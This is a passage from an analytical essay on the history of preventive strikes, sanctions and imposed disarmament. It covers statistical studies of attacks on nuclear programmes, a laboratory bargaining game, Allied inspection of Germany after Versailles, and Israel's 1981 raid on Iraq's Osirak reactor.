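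Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. But the two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. He also points out that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb.

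For a history of violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report an estimate of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would rarely produce a figure so far from zero, so past fighting clearly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. If the estimate is on the scale of a logistic regression, a common method for studying rare events, past fighting multiplies the odds by about 17, with an interval from about 2 to about 120.

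Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, so a calculation error is unlikely. The rerun did not test whether the data include the right cases, and it is hard to judge which strikes were "seriously considered". Historians know about American plans largely from memoirs and declassified files. Governments that keep their archives closed may have considered strikes that remain unknown.

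Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Yet some leaders have given these reasons for holding back. Indian officials decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback".

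How the data group cases may explain part of the discrepancy. A government that prepared a strike but cancelled it for fear of the consequences counts as a positive case, just like one that attacked. If fear of retaliation usually stops governments at the last step, such data will tend to miss its effect. There are also so few cases that a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

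### Strikes considered and dropped

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. His officials discussed attacking its plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States did not attack, in part because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

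The North Korean crisis of 1994 began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants and sought wider powers to inspect them. North Korea then announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later wrote that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. The military consequences again weighed against a strike, but this time a deal was also possible. In the Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty, and the United States and its allies promised it reactors suited to producing electricity. The deal eventually collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

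Fuhrmann lists several other strikes that never happened. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967. India came close to bombing Kahuta, and Pakistan considered hitting Indian plants in 1984. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant but didn't get it.

In a simple comparison, bombing looks very effective. None of the four nuclear programmes that were attacked is known to have produced a weapon. China, North Korea, Israel, Pakistan, India and South Africa were not attacked, and all acquired nuclear weapons, though South Africa later gave its weapons up and Israel has never admitted to having any.

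But the programmes that were attacked already differed from those that were not. Governments held back where they expected a strike to fail or to bring heavy losses, and a state that can inflict such losses is often also capable of finishing a weapon. Germany, Iraq and Syria also had reasons for failing besides the attacks. Germany lost a world war, Iraq spent a decade under sanctions and inspection before an invasion, and Syria fell into civil war. Iran's programme may not be over.

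The comparison is also biased in the other direction if attackers tend to target the most determined governments. With only four programmes on one side, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate these effects.

### Sanctions and programmes that never start

The record of sanctions has a similar problem. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. He draws on a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

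Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons and eight of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. Once Congress makes the threat of sanctions credible, those eight decide not to start. The other two have little to lose, so they start anyway and continue under sanctions. The record will then contain two uses of sanctions and no successes, even though the threat prevented eight of the ten programmes.

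The timing fits Miller's argument. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his research, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan gave way even though they had already started programmes. Both relied heavily on the United States, so a state's dependence may matter more than whether its programme has begun.

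Dependence on American protection could also reduce a state's need for its own bomb, so the state might not have built one even if Washington had never threatened sanctions. Miller counts both economic and security dependence as sources of vulnerability, which makes the fear of losing American support hard to separate from the reassurance of having it. The case studies help because they can show what worried leaders, but they cover only two countries.

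If Miller is right, the governments that end up facing sanctions, and later perhaps air strikes, are those least open to outside pressure. Air strikes may also have had a success that a count of attacks cannot show, if the example of Osirak discouraged some governments from ever starting a programme.

*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) compares sanctions with military force, threats, aid and cooperation agreements between 1945 and 2012. Most earlier studies recorded only whether a policy succeeded. This one also looks for cases in which the target sped up its programme, and tries to separate the effects of policies that a target faced at the same time. Lasting commitments to cooperate did best at getting states to scale back, while coercive policies carried the greatest risk of making things worse. Petrovics argues that this is because a state's choice of policy also reveals its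 intentions. A government faced with force or sanctions may conclude that it has a dangerous enemy and needs nuclear weapons more than before.

These results count against relying on force alone, but they probably exaggerate the difference, because states tend to offer cooperation to governments that are ready to deal and coerce those that are not. Petrovics accounts for other known influences on proliferation, but a leader's determination is hard to measure. She also counts even small steps away from a weapon as scaling back.

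In a later policy paper, Miller (2019) recommends prompt, meaningful sanctions relief once a target agrees to a bargain. He also suggests putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes. A government that expects to stay under sanctions because of its missiles or its allies gains little by giving up its nuclear programme.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

Researchers can randomly assign students to face strong or weak rivals, which they cannot do with real governments. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a game that models the commitment problem. The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player proposes a split, and a declining player accepts it or fights. A fight at either stage cancels any earlier split and ends the game. Fighting costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes a prize of 20.

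In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and cannot make a binding promise about the second, so a declining player who cares only about average winnings should always fight. If the first-stage chance is 70 per cent, fighting is worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 or 10 should keep the peace.

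| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Declining player fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of winning cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
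| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

The students understood the commitment problem. Rising players often offered all 10 tokens in the first stage but almost nothing once they were stronger, and declining players ignored non-binding promises. Yet the students fought much less often than theory predicts where war should be certain, and much more often where it should never happen.

Abbink and colleagues interpret the drop from 56.6 to 41.0 per cent as the effect of a smaller shift in power. But they reduced the shift by making the declining player weaker at the start, which also made an immediate fight less profitable. In their model, war or peace depends on the first-stage chance of winning and the cost of fighting. The exact second-stage chance does not matter as long as it is low. The result therefore cannot show that players were reacting to the shift itself.

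Binding promises helped less than they should have, because in 42 per cent of cases rising players offered less than the 11 tokens that a fight was worth. Even when they offered enough, declining players fought 32 per cent of the time.

Players fought less often when they could chat than when they could make binding promises, although in theory chat should have made no difference. They often used it to agree on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 in the first. Two governments arguing over enrichment have no such obvious halfway point, so they may find it harder to agree than the students did.

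Among pairs who stayed together for all 20 rounds, a fight was about 37 percentage points more likely if the pair had fought in the previous round. Some of this difference may be because some players were more aggressive than others. The game also reset the odds each round, whereas a real strike changes what the target can do next.

The cost of fighting had the clearest effect. When a fight cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, the declining player fought 7.8 per cent of the time, and in later rounds it almost never fought. When a fight cost 1 token, the same offer led to a fight 65.2 per cent of the time. This supports the prediction that war is more likely when fighting costs less, and it is more consistent with the American decisions on China and North Korea than with the statistical finding that attackers disregard retaliation.

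Even so, 5 tokens were worth one yuan, and the students did not have to answer to anyone for the result. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from a war between states with nuclear arsenals. The game is even further from limited enforcement, because players whose power was declining could accept the offer or fight for everything, but they could not destroy part of the other side's future strength and then go on bargaining.

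## What treaties imposed on defeated states achieved, 1808–1936

Victors in war can weaken a rival and still reach a settlement with it. According to Towle (1997), in *Enforced Disarmament From the Napoleonic Campaigns to the Gulf War*, victors disarmed their defeated enemies at every major peace conference in the previous 200 years. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, nevertheless finds surprisingly few formal arrangements of this kind in the wars of the twentieth century. Often the winner had already destroyed the loser's army, had occupied the whole country, or had won too small a victory to dictate terms. Victors impose limits mainly when the loser still has an army and they would rather not keep fighting to destroy it.

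### Prussia and the Black Sea

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806 but left its king on the throne. The Convention of Paris of September 1808 capped the Prussian army at 42,000 men for ten years and forbade a militia. Napoleon relied on diplomats, spies and the French garrisons in three fortresses on the Oder to monitor compliance, and sent no inspectors. The Prussians evaded the cap by sending some trained soldiers home and calling up recruits in their place, a practice known as the Krümper system. By early 1813 this had given them roughly 65,000 trained men, including reservists, far fewer than the 150,000 claimed in later patriotic legend.

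Prussia began to arm more openly in 1811 but stopped when Napoleon threatened it. The next year it had to send about 20,000 men to join his invasion of Russia. The cap on Prussia's army ended after little more than four years, when Napoleon's army was destroyed in Russia. Prussia introduced conscription, declared war on France in March 1813 and had roughly a quarter of a million men under arms by August. Most of them had never trained secretly under the Krümper system, so that training mattered less than France's sudden inability to punish open recruitment.

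The Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on the Black Sea coast or war fleets on the sea. Each could keep only six steamships of up to 800 tons and four lighter vessels of up to 200 tons. The ban favoured the Ottomans, who could keep a fleet in the Mediterranean and bring it through the Straits in wartime. No commission checked compliance, but a battle fleet is hard to hide, and foreign consuls could live in the Black Sea ports. Russia largely complied, although it subsidised a commercial steamship company whose vessels its navy could use in a war.

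Britain, France and Austria had agreed to treat a breach of the settlement as grounds for war. That threat lost most of its force in 1870, when Prussia and its German allies defeated France. In October Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the naval clauses, and in March 1871 a conference in London abolished them. The ban had lasted more than fourteen years, and its effects lasted longer. When Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1877, it still had no proper battle fleet on the Black Sea and had to arm merchant steamers. Lack of money probably explains part of this slow recovery.

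### How the Allies inspected Germany

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, restricted its army to 100,000 volunteers in seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so Germany could not pass large numbers of recruits through the ranks as Prussia had done. The treaty allowed a navy of 15,000 men with six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. It banned tanks, submarines, poison gas and any air force, and it abolished the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. Germany also had to dismantle its fortifications west of a line 50 kilometres east of the Rhine. The French commander, Marshal Foch, had wanted to control military spending as well, but the Allies left this out, and Germany later invested heavily in military research.

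The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, based in Berlin under a French general, Charles Nollet, checked that Germany complied with the limits on its army. One branch counted soldiers, another supervised the surrender and destruction of weapons, and a third dealt with fortifications. Separate commissions covered the navy and aircraft. Inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, and Germany paid for them. German authorities had to destroy the weapons while the inspectors watched, whereas UN inspectors did much of this work under the 1991 ceasefire terms for Iraq.

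Nollet put his staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. In *Disarmament in Perspective*, Burns and Urquidi (1968) consider this too few for the job. Tanner counts 33,381 inspections over 39 and a half months of activity, or about 28 a day. France dominated the work. After the United States declined to take part, French officers filled the places reserved for Americans, giving France four of the nine votes on the Commission's council.

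The inspectors started late because the treaty did not take effect until January 1920, almost seven months after Germany signed it, while the Allies waited for an American decision. By then the German army had demobilised unsupervised, and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed into civilian hands. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in April 1920 that nobody could yet accurately estimate how many machine guns and rifles Germany had (Hansard, 1920). Without that figure, the inspectors could not establish that all the surplus had gone.

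Even so, the inspectors oversaw the destruction of a great many weapons. By July 1922, according to Hansard (1922), Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and gun barrels, and all but 74 had been scrapped. Tanner quotes a newspaper count from spring 1922 of about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aeroplanes. *Disarming Germany*, a newspaper report of December 1924, gives lower totals of 4.5 million rifles and 87,000 machine guns. It counts only weapons destroyed under the Commission's direction, so the difference may be weapons that Germany scrapped, or claimed to have scrapped, without supervision.

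The treaty did not define "war material", so officers had to decide case by case whether a field kitchen or a lorry counted. Factories were harder to judge than guns because the same materials and machinery could serve civilian and military production. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and explosives, and General Francis Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, admitted that the machinery for making sporting and military rifles was practically the same. The Commission stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, home of the arms manufacturer Krupp, over German objections.

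German liaison officers delayed visits, failed to turn up or insisted that they needed higher authority to answer a question. In one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns. The Commission began paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped to find, with money the German government had to provide. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million.

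### Threats, the Ruhr and the inspectors' departure

The Commission could not punish obstruction itself. It had to ask the Allied governments to act, and they disagreed about why Germany was behind schedule. Hansard (1920) gives the Commission's estimate that the German army still had 270,000 men in May 1920, when it should already have been down to 100,000. At a conference in San Remo that April, the British and Italian prime ministers had blamed the weakness of the German government, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, had blamed bad faith. Among the inspectors, Bingham thought the German government was anxious to comply quickly, while the fortifications branch thought the delay was deliberate.

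The Allies extended the deadline to January 1921 and threatened to occupy more territory if Germany missed it. Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men by the end of 1920 but had left much else undone. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless it met their demands on disarmament and reparations, the payments it owed for war damage. Germany agreed, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the military terms.

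In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over reparations rather than disarmament. Britain did not take part. Germany responded with passive resistance and refused to admit any inspection team that included French or Belgian officers. The inspectors made only three visits that year, and regular inspection did not resume until September 1924. In 1923 the Allies also changed the Commission's voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto and slowed its work further.

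When the inspectors returned, they made more than 2,000 visits in about five months. Tanner reports that they found Germany in compliance in 95 per cent of cases. This percentage overstates Germany's compliance, because the remaining cases included some of the most important. The army had re-established the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits, and many arms factories had not converted to civilian work.

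The Allies were due to leave the northern zone of the Rhineland, which they had occupied since the war, in January 1925, but they stayed to punish Germany for violating the treaty. In June they gave Germany a list of thirteen violations and promised to leave once it had corrected them. Krupp began to demolish its gun-making plants in October, and the last Allied troops left the zone in January 1926, although several points were still in dispute.

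Germany thus complied more readily when it could prevent an occupation, as in 1921, or end one, as in 1925, than it did while French troops held the Ruhr. This supports the view that a threat works best when the target expects relief for complying. The comparison is imperfect, however, because disarmament was not the reason for the Ruhr occupation, and in 1925 Germany was also negotiating the Locarno treaties, which settled its western borders and offered it a way back into European diplomacy.

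The Allies dissolved the Commission on 31 January 1927 while still arguing with Germany about fortifications on its eastern border. John Morgan, a British general who had served on it, later said the Allies had withdrawn it, despite known violations, in return for the Locarno treaties. Days before the Allies agreed to the withdrawal, the *Manchester Guardian* had reported that the German army was producing warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union.

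### What the inspectors missed

Inspectors could enter any building in Germany but had no right to inspect sites abroad. In March 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers signed a contract with the German army to build planes in the Soviet Union. German officers later trained pilots at Lipetsk and worked on tanks at Kazan. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague that kept up with submarine technology. Burns and Urquidi doubt that such private work abroad broke the treaty.

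Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the Commission detected every significant evasion. They concede that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians to find. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their own finding that the work in the Soviet Union did not become public until 1926, unless that work was insignificant.

The Treaty of Versailles left Germany with few weapons. In 1931 its army had ten working tanks and 70 military aircraft, after giving up thousands of planes a decade earlier. In March 1933 its commanders reported that they had enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. But Germany had gained designs, test results and trained specialists, which took up little space and could not be destroyed by inspectors. Tanner considers the violations that produced these gains more serious than the secret training of soldiers.

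### From evasion to open rearmament

Germany did not rush to rearm when the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll, cited by Burns and Urquidi, studied the German army's mobilisation plans and found no significant acceleration after 1927. German governments did not want to endanger their foreign policy, many Germans supported disarmament, and foreign military attachés were still watching. After 1929 there was also little money to spare. The limits held for about six years with no inspectors in the country, which suggests that inspection was only one of the reasons they held.

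Hitler came to power in January 1933 and decided late that year to triple the army. Burns and Urquidi's figures show how quickly it then grew:

| Date | Size of the German army |
|---|---|
| End of 1920 | 100,000 |
| October 1933 | About 140,000 (French estimate) |
| Late summer 1934 | About 170,000 |
| October 1934 | 240,000 (ordered) |
| March 1935 | 550,000 (announced target) |

Hitler tried to keep this expansion secret until the Saar, a coal-mining region under League of Nations administration, returned to Germany on 1 March 1935. He feared France would occupy the Saar if he broke the treaty too openly. On 9 March he announced that Germany had an air force, and a week later he brought back conscription. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect replaced the treaty's naval limits. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, in breach of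 Versailles and Locarno, and France did not use force to remove them.

France and Britain did not resist German rearmament, although they knew about it. In August 1933 France sent Britain a file on the subject, and in October French generals gave a British attaché an estimate of the German army's size that later proved quite accurate. The British Foreign Office avoided discussing the file for months because it did not want to disrupt the disarmament conference then meeting in Geneva.

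### Resentment or lost will

Tanner argues that the political damage done by forced disarmament eventually outweighed any gain in security. Uniformed foreign officers could enter any German factory or barracks, which many Germans found humiliating. The Treaty of Versailles also left Germany defenceless against further Allied coercion, as the Ruhr occupation showed, which gave its leaders a reason to rearm in secret. In 1933 the German general Wilhelm Groener blamed the abolition of conscription for driving young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis. But Groener had an interest in discrediting the treaty, and economic collapse also helps to explain the Nazis' rise.

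Tanner puts more of the blame on a broken promise than on the limits. The treaty presented German disarmament as the first step towards disarmament by everyone, but the other powers never followed. One obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman relate that France would not accept limits without inspections, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses.

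Burns and Urquidi give more weight to enforcement. They think the Allies achieved their basic aim, because Germany was still largely disarmed in 1932. They agree with the chief of the British general staff, who wrote in January 1930 that the German army was no menace to the peace of Europe. In their view, the crucial problem after 1933 was that Britain and France knew about the violations and did nothing. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, similarly argues that when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland, it took advantage of France's unwillingness to act.

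The timing favours the second explanation. Germans resented the treaty as bitterly in 1921 as in 1935, yet in 1921 they gave way to an ultimatum. Hitler's caution until Germany regained the Saar suggests that even he took the threat of French force seriously. Resentment alone therefore cannot explain when the limits collapsed, though it may explain why a German government wanted to break them at the first safe opportunity. If so, the Allies would have had to keep up the threat indefinitely.

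The two explanations also overlap, because by the 1930s many people in Britain, one of the victors, thought that the treaty had been too harsh and that Germany was entitled to arm as others did. Burns and Urquidi attribute much of Britain's reluctance to enforce the limits to this belief. If they are right, a harsher limit may be harder to maintain, because the enforcing state's public turns against it sooner.

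The earlier cases partly fit this pattern. Prussia and Russia resented their limits and abandoned them when the power that had threatened them lost a war. Britain and France had suffered no defeat in 1935, so their loss of will matters more in the German case. The limits lasted a little over four years in Prussia, fourteen on the Black Sea and fifteen in Germany, measured from the date each treaty took effect to its open repudiation.

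Other chapters of Tanner's book extend the comparison beyond 1945. Finland's limits lasted from 1947 until 1990, though generous reinterpretation let it buy some forbidden aircraft and missiles. Italy escaped its limits within a few years because the United States wanted it as an armed ally. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria broke theirs with encouragement from the Soviet Union, which had helped impose them. Imposed limits can therefore last for decades, but they seldom last once the victors no longer want them.

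These cases can show how long limits lasted and what was happening when they ended, but not why they ended, because resentful losers and distracted victors usually appear together. Separating the two causes would require a state that resented its limits while the victors kept enforcing them for decades, or one that kept its limits after the victors had lost interest. Japan after 1945 comes closest to the second case, because no treaty capped its forces and it restrained them under its own constitution, though the Allies had first occupied the whole country.

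## Two strikes on single reactors: Iraq 1981 and Syria 2007

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. It had no equivalent of the signed treaty, inspectors and troops on the Rhine that the Allies had when they disarmed Germany. Each time it destroyed one site and withdrew, and neither country is known to have built a nuclear weapon. But Iraq started a secret weapons programme within months of the raid, while Syria, as far as outsiders can tell, gave up.

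### The reactor outside Baghdad

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), that reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, and a much smaller one for training. Osirak sat in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs many of the neutrons that could otherwise turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Its fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235, so it contained little uranium-238. To make plutonium in quantity, Iraq would have had to place natural uranium in or around the core.

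Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted close supervision of Osirak. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that French personnel were to stay until 1989 and that France promised to withhold new fuel if Iraq misused the reactor. The first fuel, which arrived in 1980, weighed about 12 kilograms and contained some 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the amount the IAEA assumes a bomb requires.

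Israel first asked France to cancel the sale, then leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor's core was stored before shipment, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project, but the project continued. In October 1980 the prime minister, Menachem Begin, proposed an air strike to his security cabinet. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a weapon or feared the political cost, but Begin prevailed.

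The Israeli government said after the raid that it had learned Iraq's Osirak reactor would start up in July or September 1981, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive material (statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*). On 7 June, eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs on the reactor in less than two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). The CIA found in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs destroyed the containment vessel and control room but did little or no damage to many underground components. The French fuel also survived.

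Days later Begin said, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" for use against Israel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) treats this as the start of the Begin Doctrine, a standing commitment to carry out more such raids.

On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It also called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, which Israel has not done, but it imposed no sanctions. Israel had justified the raid by calling IAEA safeguards a sham. In the CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981), American intelligence agencies expected the resulting debate to weaken a system whose main value was to make cheating politically damaging.

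### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

Estimates of Osirak's plutonium output differ by a factor of eight or more. The last column below divides 8 kilograms, the IAEA's working figure for one plutonium bomb, by each estimate. Reiter puts the minimum for the most sophisticated designs at 5 kilograms, but doubts that Iraq could have built such a bomb.

| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
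|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in empty core positions | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, uranium blanket around the core | Up to 10 kg | About 10 months |

Other estimates fall outside this range. Soon after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, assumed 25 kilograms a year.

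The two CIA figures help explain the spread. With natural uranium only in the core's empty positions, the reactor would have made about 1 kilogram a year, and only if it ran constantly at full power. A blanket of natural uranium around the core might have raised this to 10 kilograms, but the CIA believed strongly that Iraq could not easily have built one without the French or the IAEA noticing. Iraq would also have needed perhaps six loads of fuel, instead of three or four, to keep the reactor running steadily at full power.

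Reiter adds that making one bomb's worth would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. Over four years, that is more than one every working day, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. Imad Khadduri, who worked in the Iraqi programme, called the idea "delusional". Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, wrote in 1998 that Iraq had believed it could evade the inspectors, but conceded in 2003 that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

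Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq kept IAEA inspectors away for several months after Iran's attack in 1980, on the pretext that the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, however, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that nobody had arranged for cameras at the reactor. Reiter replies that the detailed inspection rules were still unwritten because the reactor had not started up, and that they would very probably have included cameras. He may well be right, but his case then relies partly on a system that never operated at Osirak. His case is also weaker for the years after 1989, when Iraq would no longer have had to accept French staff.

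Even then France could have stopped the reactor by withholding fuel. It was also planning to change the fuel. In the late 1970s French engineers had developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to only about 7 per cent, too little for a bomb. Iraq had rejected it, but six months after the raid France decided that any rebuilt reactor would have to use it. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on Caramel even without the raid, once it was commercially available. The CIA thought the change would stop Iraq from making a bomb out of fresh fuel but not from making plutonium.

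Judging the reactor by its plutonium output may also misread its purpose. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer writes that recent evidence confirms Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak. Iraq wanted the know-how to use a more suitable, uninspected reactor if it later acquired one. On this account, the raid deprived Iraq of some years of training, but not of plutonium it had planned to put in a bomb.

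### The secret programme of 1981–90

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to reconstruct what happened after the 1981 raid. She finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

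By her account, Iraq's effort was drifting before the raid. The regime had imprisoned two leading scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani for alleged links to a banned party and Jafar Dhia Jafar after he complained about al-Shahristani's arrest. Work on a weapon would have needed larger facilities that inspectors did not visit and steadier political direction, and Iraq had neither.

Saddam then released Jafar. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the bombed reactor in 1982, dated the release to early July 1981 in a statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy. According to Reiter, Jafar was back at work in September. In a passage quoted by the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq set up a clandestine weapons programme that month, with its own organisation and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam.

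Jafar later recalled that Saddam had told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have revealed its intentions. Inspectors could therefore keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. According to Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector whom Reiter cites, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories, and to fit them with walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

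The new programme concentrated on enriching uranium. One method, electromagnetic separation, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The other used centrifuges, for which Iraq obtained West German technology. In 1985 Iraq also began Project 182, a secret heavy-water reactor that was to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from Osirak. Iraq was abandoning the project by 1988, and the IAEA later concluded that it had never gone beyond theoretical studies.

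By August 1990, when it invaded Kuwait, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that these would have produced enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994, and then about half a bomb's worth a year. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, expected enough for two bombs by 1995 if electromagnetic separation was included. After the invasion, Iraq planned a shortcut using the French fuel that had survived the raid, together with 14 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 80 per cent, which some 50 new centrifuges were to enrich further. The two stocks contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. Some UN inspectors thought the plan might have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because Iraq still had to build the centrifuges and solve several problems of bomb design.

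"Threshold" therefore overstates Iraq's position in 1990, unless it means that Iraq had most of the necessary knowledge and equipment within reach. Iraq's chief scientist estimated that the country was three or four years from having enough material by the regular route.

The accounts agree that the programme grew after the raid, but nobody has firmly established by how much. Reiter reports a rise from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. His sources are Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. Saddam's defector son-in-law called Hamza a professional liar, and Albright, once Hamza's co-author, accused him of exaggeration. Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point gives a tenfold increase in both scientists and money. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*, gives a staff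 of 5,000. The figures may cover different periods or count different kinds of worker.

American intelligence was slow to detect the growth, although some analysts had expected it. On 17 August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have heightened its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). In June 1983, nearly two years after the secret programme began, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It believed that Iraq was moving steadily towards an eventual capability and paying more attention to secrecy, but it thought the material would depend on a reactor from abroad. Foreigners had at least known where to look when Osirak was under inspection, whereas the CIA missed the turn to enrichment.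 Braut-Hegghammer warns in her policy brief that strikes can create this kind of false security.

### The case that the raid worked

Tamsett defends the raid by arguing that destroying the reactor forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for enrichment, the slower route that Braut-Hegghammer also describes, which presented problems Iraq could not solve in time. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, adds that the raid delayed the programme just enough to leave Saddam without a bomb in the Gulf War of 1991. Sanctions and inspections after that war removed what remained. In September 1990, as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, Israeli specialists told the Los Angeles Times that without the raid Iraq would already have made enough plutonium at Osirak for nuclear weapons (*‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*).

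Nobody disputes that Israel destroyed the reactor, that Iraq then enriched uranium in secret, or that it had no bomb in 1991. The factual disagreements are about what Iraq had before the raid. Tamsett estimates that the reactor could make at least three times as much plutonium as Israel itself estimated. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both think the raid backfired, but Reiter says Iraq already had a weapons programme before the raid, with plans to use plutonium from Osirak, while Braut-Hegghammer dates the programme from September 1981. Some of the evidence for an earlier start is weak, such as the claim, from Hamza's memoir, that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb.

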